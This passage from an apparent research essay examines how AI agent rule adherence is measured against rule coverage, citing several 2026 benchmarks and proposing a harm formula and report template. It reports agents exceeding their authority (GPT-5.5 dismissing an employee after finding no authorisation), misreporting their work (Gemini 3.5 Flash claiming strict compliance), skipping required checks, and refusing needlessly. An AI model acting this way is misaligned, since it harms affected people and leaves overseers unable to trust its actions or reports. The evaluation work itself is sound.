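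*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) solves part of this problem by starting from the tools as well as the text. Its extraction process assigns every instruction in the policy to a workflow step, or lists it as excluded and gives a reason. It also checks that some workflow authorises each tool that can change something. The refund agent can change delivery addresses, yet none of its four rules mentions addresses. Comparing the rules with a list of tools reveals that gap, while reading the rules line by line wouldn't. The same check would have caught the gap in Li and colleagues' server-management skill, which had a safeguard for adding a server but not for removing one.

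### Whether formal notation is what helps

Much of this work assumes that people find more errors when they write requirements in a formal language. In *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, Habli and Rae (2014) accept that many case studies report errors found this way, but doubt that anyone has established the cause. The benefit could come from the precision of the notation, but also from restating the requirements in any new form, the expertise of the people who do it, the hours they spend, or the programs that check the result.

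They propose an experiment in which participants restate a set of requirements while the researchers vary each of these factors and count the problems found. For each explanation, someone who believes it would have to agree beforehand that the test was fair. The paper has no results. Leveson made a similar complaint 14 years earlier, writing that nobody had tested the idea in an experiment. She had seen many formal specifications that left out extremely important information.

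The A-7 study helps separate the explanations. The requirements were already in precise tables when the two expert teams reviewed them, and the program still found at least 17 more errors in about four minutes. The notation hadn't changed, so it can't explain the additional errors. Many of the conflicts in the weapons table were also in the earlier prose documents, so experts had restated those requirements in a formal notation without removing them. Both facts favour automation, at least for errors as simple as an uncovered case or an overlap.

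In *AutoReq*, Naumchev, Meyer and colleagues (2017) translated a published model of an aircraft's landing gear into a programming language and ran an automatic prover on it. The prover found a significant error, even though the landing gear is one of the most widely discussed examples in the field and the model's creators had used formal methods themselves. This again favours automation, although the team also brought fresh expertise, and successes of this kind are more likely to be published than failures.

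Restating the requirements may help even without a prover. The analysts who examined the cockpit displays found about 20 real or possible gaps using informal diagrams and a list of questions. Habli and Rae also point out that formal notation needs a precise description of the system, and that freezing requirements that are still changing may do harm. That matters to a shop that revises its returns policy every season.

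For a rule set as small as the shop's, the evidence favours using an ordinary table and a short program to check it, rather than a specialised formal language. The difficult part is deciding what each empty or contested row should contain, and only the shop can do that.

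## Measuring and reporting adherence once coverage is known

Published benchmarks report only adherence. An adherence score is far more informative alongside an estimate of coverage, because together they give a rough idea of how much harm to expect.

### What current scores count

Four studies show how much the meaning of a score can vary. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel et al., 2026) tests agents that work in a web browser. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) tests whether agents follow long company handbooks. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz et al., 2026) looks for agents that reach an allowed result without checking that it was allowed. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) compares agents with and without software that enforces their rules.

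| Study | Who wrote the rules | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | The researchers, after reading 36 incident summaries and consulting ten senior staff | The agent doesn't finish the task, or breaks any rule attached to it | 15% of tasks passed |
| Panavas and colleagues | Industry experts, who adapted real company policies | Any of about 13 checks on the finished work fails | 52.3% of attempts passed (best models, November 2026) |
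| Rabinovich and colleagues | The developers of an airline benchmark | The result is right, but the agent never looked up the facts it depended on | 8% to 17% of runs that changed a booking |
| Hong and colleagues | The developers of two benchmarks, and an AI model for a third | The agent attempts an action that breaks an enforceable rule | 20% to 78% of runs without enforcement |

### Completion under Policy

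ST-WebAgentBench attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three business web applications. Its main measure, Completion under Policy, is the share of all tasks that the agent finishes without breaking any rule. The three agents tested finished 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% within the rules, so they broke a rule in about 38% of the tasks they finished. All three used GPT-4o, an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

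Completion under Policy penalises failure to finish tasks as well as rule-breaking, so an agent that never finishes a task scores zero even if it breaks no rules. Dividing the score by the completion rate gives the share of finished tasks that stayed within the rules. By this ratio, the agent WebVoyager appears most compliant, at 80%, while the other two agents score just under 60%. Levy and colleagues attribute WebVoyager's few violations to its limited ability, since it seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply.

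The researchers sorted their rules into six categories, which together account for 95% of the causes in the incidents they reviewed. This figure measures coverage of categories, and coverage of situations could be much lower. For example, one rule in the "user consent" category requires the agent to ask before it clicks the button that creates a group. The category then counts as covered, even if no rule protects the other buttons on the page. The researchers also started with ten categories and dropped cost awareness, so an agent that chose a needlessly expensive database could still get full marks.

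### Company handbooks

Each of HANDBOOK.md's 65 tasks places an agent in a fictional company with its own files, email and chat, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request is usually short, such as "handle today's unread emails according to the handbook". Task builders changed the names, thresholds and procedures in the handbook for every task, so an agent can't rely on having seen a similar one.

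The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led with 21.9% when the benchmark came out in June 2026, and that the newer Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2% on the July leaderboard. Both figures are averages over four attempts at each task, and an attempt passes only if it meets every check. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place at 52.3%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboard page.

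About 72% of the checks test whether the agent did the required work, so an attempt can fail because a spreadsheet is missing a column. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed check per attempt, Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%. They argue against relaxing the grading, because the missed check is often an approval or a limit. In one task, a better handbook would not have prevented the violation, because the existing one already named two people who could authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was neither of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt that the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for the required authorisation, noted that there was none and dismissed the employee anyway.

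The other 28% of the checks test for things the agent should not have done, including changes nobody asked for. In one task, the agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar that already holds 283 events, and it fails unless the calendar ends with exactly 286. A check like this can detect harm that no rule mentions. If a test of the refund agent allowed at most one refund per order, the agent would fail because of the second £150 payment, even though it followed all four rules.

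The agents' own reports were unreliable, as in ROGUE-AI's tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request that relied on an expired laboratory result it had not opened, then reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

### The right result without the check

Suppose an airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels the flight without opening the reservation. If the customer told the truth, the final state of the database is correct, and the agent passes a test that checks only that state. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near miss.

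Their program finds near misses by working backwards from each action that changed something. It uses ToolGuard, a system that turns policy documents into code (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*). For example, the code has to look up the booking time to decide whether the policy allows a cancellation. If the agent never obtained that time from any of its tools, the program records a near miss.

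The researchers ran six models 200 times each on airline tasks. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed something, or 4% to 9% of all runs. Models with more violations did not consistently have more near misses, so an adherence score can't replace the near-miss rate.

Whether a near miss is a violation depends on the wording of the rule. If an agent cancels a reservation without opening it, and the booking happens to be less than 24 hours old, the agent has broken "check the booking time before cancelling" but not "cancel only within 24 hours of booking". Under either wording, the next customer who lies about or misremembers when they booked will get a cancellation they aren't entitled to.

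The exact rates are uncertain. Agents most often skipped the check on a flight's status, which relied on one of two tools that the researchers had added to the benchmark. The results also depended on which model wrote the code that searched the agents' records. In a trial on two agents, one model's code put the near-miss rates at 17% and 20%, but a researcher who read the records found 7% for both. The study used another model's code, which matched the researcher's labels exactly.

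The method can find only checks that the written policy implies. The refund agent never checked for an earlier payment, but none of its four rules depended on whether there was one, so the program would not record a near miss.

### Rules that software enforces

Symbolic guardrails are rules that ordinary code enforces. For example, the code might confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer asking to cancel it. Hong and colleagues examined the rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 74% of them. Nearly all of those needed only simple checks. The other 26% concerned matters such as tone, invented information and whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

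Without the guardrails, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of runs. GPT-5 had both the lowest rate, on airline tasks, and the highest, on medical records with unrestricted tools and users who were trying to trick it. With the guardrails, agents cannot break these rules, because the code rejects every action that would break one. The researchers therefore list 100% of those runs as safe.

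The 100% compliance figure applies only to the rules in the guardrail code. The guardrails enforced 42 of the 51 rules that applied to the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant and 23 of 57 for the medical assistant. They also raised the in-car assistant's score from 83% to 97% on the benchmark's broader measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on an AI judge.

The medical rules show that a perfect score can reveal little about coverage. The original benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers asked an AI model to write 50 rules, then ran an automated hazard analysis that proposed 5,138 more. To keep the work manageable, they took a random 4% of these, merged similar ones and sampled again, which left 38 after they split up compound rules and removed duplicates. This was reasonable for a study of whether code can enforce rules. Many of the 5,138 were probably repeats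 or irrelevant, but a random sample is no more likely to include the most serious hazards than minor ones. An agent could score 100% on the final list even if the thousands of proposals that nobody examined included a serious hazard.

The in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with the guardrails and 59% without them. Success rates on airline tasks also rose, but the increases could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a blocked agent learns from the error message why its action was unacceptable and tries a better one.

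### How the choice of tests changes the score

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a flight-booking agent with 20 rules. A fixed set of scripted conversations exposed violations of only one rule. The researchers then trained an AI model to play a customer and look for rules the agent would break, which exposed violations of 11. An evaluator with only the scripts could have reported that the agent kept 19 of its 20 rules.

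The trained auditor searched for failures, so its result shows which rules can fail. Estimating how often they fail in ordinary use would require a sample of ordinary requests. A shop needs both measurements because most of its customers are honest but a few will look for weaknesses.

Unclear rules distort scores differently. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* audited an airline benchmark and found that ambiguous clauses affected seven of its 50 tasks. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its attempts at those seven tasks and 64.5% of its attempts at the rest. Two other models' pass rates were only about five percentage points lower on the ambiguous tasks. GPT-5's gap was probably larger because it more often chose a defensible reading that differed from the answer key, though seven tasks with four attempts each are a small sample. The benchmark's maintainers later settled two of the tasks by giving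 opposite answers to the same question about the policy. Evaluators who report the affected tasks separately avoid presenting a dispute about wording as disobedience.

Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no safety requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Scores on these benchmarks may be useful, but they measure agreement with the evaluator's expectations rather than adherence to rules.

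### Estimating harm from adherence and coverage

A simple formula combines adherence with coverage:

harm = H[c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − j)]

H is the number of hazardous situations the agent meets, c is coverage, a is adherence in covered situations, and j is the share of uncovered situations in which the agent's own judgement avoids harm. The c(1 − a) term gives the harm from violations, and the (1 − c)(1 − j) term gives compliant harm, which occurs when no rule is broken.

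The formula assumes that every violation in a hazardous situation causes harm, and that following a correct, clear rule always prevents it. Near misses show that some of these violations cause no harm, so the formula tends to overstate the share of harm due to violations. It also leaves out slips and treats all harms as equally serious.

Suppose the refund agent meets 100 hazardous situations in a year:

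| Case | c | a | j | Harm from violations | Compliant harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Higher adherence | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20 | 20.6 |
| Higher coverage | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Better judgement | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Low adherence | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| Low adherence, higher coverage | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 36 | 10 | 46 |

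At the starting point, the agent follows its rules 95% of the time and still causes 23 harms, 20 of them without breaking a rule. Raising adherence to 99% prevents only two or three harms, while raising coverage to 80% prevents nine. The higher coverage removes ten harms that broke no rule and adds one violation, because the agent now has more rules to break.

Each newly covered situation reduces the expected harm by a − j, which is 0.45 here. If the agent's judgement is as reliable as its adherence, a new rule does not reduce the expected harm. With j at 0.95, the total stays at five whether coverage is 60% or 80%. The value of more rules therefore depends on how well the agent acts without them, and the experiments with vague requests suggest that this varies greatly with the type of gap. An organisation should estimate j separately for each hazard if it can.

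### When violations should come first

One could object that agents still break so many existing rules that adding missing ones can wait. The best models fail nearly half of the HANDBOOK.md tasks, and ignored instructions are developers' most common complaint about their coding agents.

The formula supports this objection when adherence is low. With coverage at 60% and judgement at 50%, violations cause more than half of the harm whenever adherence is below about 67%. New rules also prevent little harm when adherence is low. At 55% adherence, raising coverage from 60% to 80% reduces the total only from 47 harms to 46, because the agent breaks almost half of the new rules.

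A score for whole tasks makes adherence look lower than it is for single rules. A HANDBOOK.md task has 12.7 checks on average, and one failure fails the attempt. If failures were independent, an agent that passed 52.3% of attempts would meet about 95% of the individual checks, since 0.95 to the power of 12.7 is roughly 0.52. Failures tend to cluster in the same attempts, so the true average is probably somewhat lower. Even so, the best current models may be closer to the starting point in the table than to the cases with low adherence. The comparison is rough because many of the checks don't involve hazards.

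Violations of an existing rule deserve priority when a simple check in code can prevent them, because the organisation can then raise adherence to that rule to 100% without waiting for a better model. After that, how to divide effort between preventing violations and finding missing rules depends on which problems remain. In publicised incidents, only about one harm in ten has a broken explicit rule as its recorded cause, which suggests that an organisation shouldn't wait for near-perfect adherence before it looks for missing rules.

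### The cost of adding rules

Every new rule can conflict with the existing ones. Four rules form six pairs that could conflict, and 40 rules form 780. In the benchmark that *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* audited, the airline policy has 24 conditional clauses and 15 known gaps or ambiguities, while the retail policy has 13 clauses and two known gaps or ambiguities. Two policies are too few to establish a trend, but a shop that adds a rule should at least rerun its mechanical checks.

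New rules can also make an agent refuse too much, as a flat ban on refunds to new cards would. A test containing only dangerous requests will not reveal this, because an agent can pass by refusing everything. Completion under Policy penalizes unnecessary refusals, since an agent gets no credit for a task it didn't finish.

Longer rulebooks may be harder to follow. Liu, Wang and colleagues observe in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that these documents grow with the business and that complex policies require more reasoning from the agent. The most direct figures come from ST-WebAgentBench, where Completion under Policy was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed.

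Much of this drop occurs because a task with more rules offers more chances to break one, though Levy and colleagues take it as a sign that agents can't handle many constraints at once. If agents completed about 24% of the tasks in each group, they kept the only rule in 75% of the completed single-rule tasks. If they kept each of six rules equally reliably, 18% of completed six-rule tasks would have no violations. The observed share was higher, at about 29%, so the drop is not evidence that agents kept each rule less reliably when they had more of them.

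Even if adherence falls as rules accumulate, the formula shows that raising coverage from 60% to 80% reduces the total as long as adherence stays above about 84%. The shop can also put new rules in the payment system, where they don't add to what the agent has to remember. Hong and colleagues suggest shortening the agent's instructions by removing enforced rules, though they didn't test this. Keeping a few of those rules may help the agent choose an allowed action the first time.

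### Testing for harm as well as violations

To measure compliant harm, an evaluator has to create situations where harm is possible and see whether it happens. The scenarios should come from the hazard list, not from the rules. For the overpayment hazard, the shop might simulate a customer who asks twice, one who returns half an order, and one whose bank has already reversed the charge. It should also include ordinary requests that the agent ought to fulfil, to catch needless refusals.

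The agent then works in a copy of the shop's systems, and the evaluator records their state before and after. This record has to include things that should not have changed. Some benchmarks have begun to do this. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), for example, checks a "protected state" along with the state the agent was supposed to produce.

Two people then decide independently whether each outcome was harmful. They need the list of losses and the two records, but they should not see the agent's rules or its own account. A reviewer who knows that the rules allowed the second refund may be inclined to accept it, even though the shop refunded £300 for a £150 coat. Someone else scores the same runs against the rules, and the evaluator combines the results.

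If the shop ran 100 scenarios and got the results at the formula's starting point, the combined table would be:

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent broke a rule | 3 | 0 |
| Agent broke no rule | 20 | 77 |

An adherence score for the whole test would be 97%, because the agent broke a rule in only three of the 100 scenarios. This is higher than the 95% for covered situations because the whole test includes situations with no rule to break. Only 80 scenarios ended without compliant harm, and only 77 without any harm. Every violation in this example caused harm, but a real test would probably include some harmless ones, such as near misses and violations of rules that are stricter than they need to be.

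The same test gives estimates for the formula. Coverage is the share of scenarios with a correct and clear rule, and judgement is the share of the remaining scenarios that ended without harm. These estimates are uncertain when the samples are small. If 20 of 40 uncovered scenarios ended without harm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The shop should also give more weight to hazards that arise often, because a test with one scenario per hazard counts a daily event and a yearly one equally.

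The test omits hazards that the analysts missed, so the measured coverage is probably too high. If the rules cover 60% of the listed hazards, and the analysts estimate that they found 90% of all hazards, coverage is closer to 54%.

Harm found in the tests or in use should lead to a change in the rules or the surrounding software. The shop first checks whether the agent broke a rule or no rule covered the case, since the first calls for enforcement and the second for a new rule. It then adds the scenario to the test and reruns the older ones, in case the change has caused a conflict. Some scenarios should stay hidden from the people who write the rules. Otherwise the shop will fit the rules to the test, and the results will improve faster than the agent's behaviour with customers.

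### What an adherence report should contain

The headline result should give adherence and coverage together, for example "the agent followed its rules in 95% of covered situations, and the rules cover about 54% of hazardous situations". It should also state whether the agent had one attempt or several. On CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 67% on single attempts but 58% when it must succeed on all three attempts.

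A full report on the refund agent might contain these items, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | Model and software versions, list of tools, test date |
| Rules | Nine rules, with their text, author and date; the payment system enforces four |
| Choice of tests | 100 scenarios from the hazard list and 50 ordinary requests, one attempt each |
| Use of each rule | Every rule applied at least five times, except the data-protection rule, which applied twice |
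| Adherence | 57 of 60 covered situations (95%, with a plausible range of 86% to 98%); enforced rules also listed separately |
| Near misses | In 6 of 80 runs that changed something, the agent reached an allowed result without the necessary check |
| Unclear rules | Four scenarios turned on the two-parcel problem; scores given with and without them |
| Coverage | 60 of 100 scenarios had a correct and clear rule; the analysts estimate that they missed 10% of hazards |
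| Harm | 23 of 100 scenarios, 20 of them with no broken rule, listed by type and cost |
| Judgement | No harm in 20 of the 40 uncovered scenarios |
| Needless refusals | 4 of 50 ordinary requests |
| Incidents since the last report | Two double refunds; the payment system now rejects repeats |
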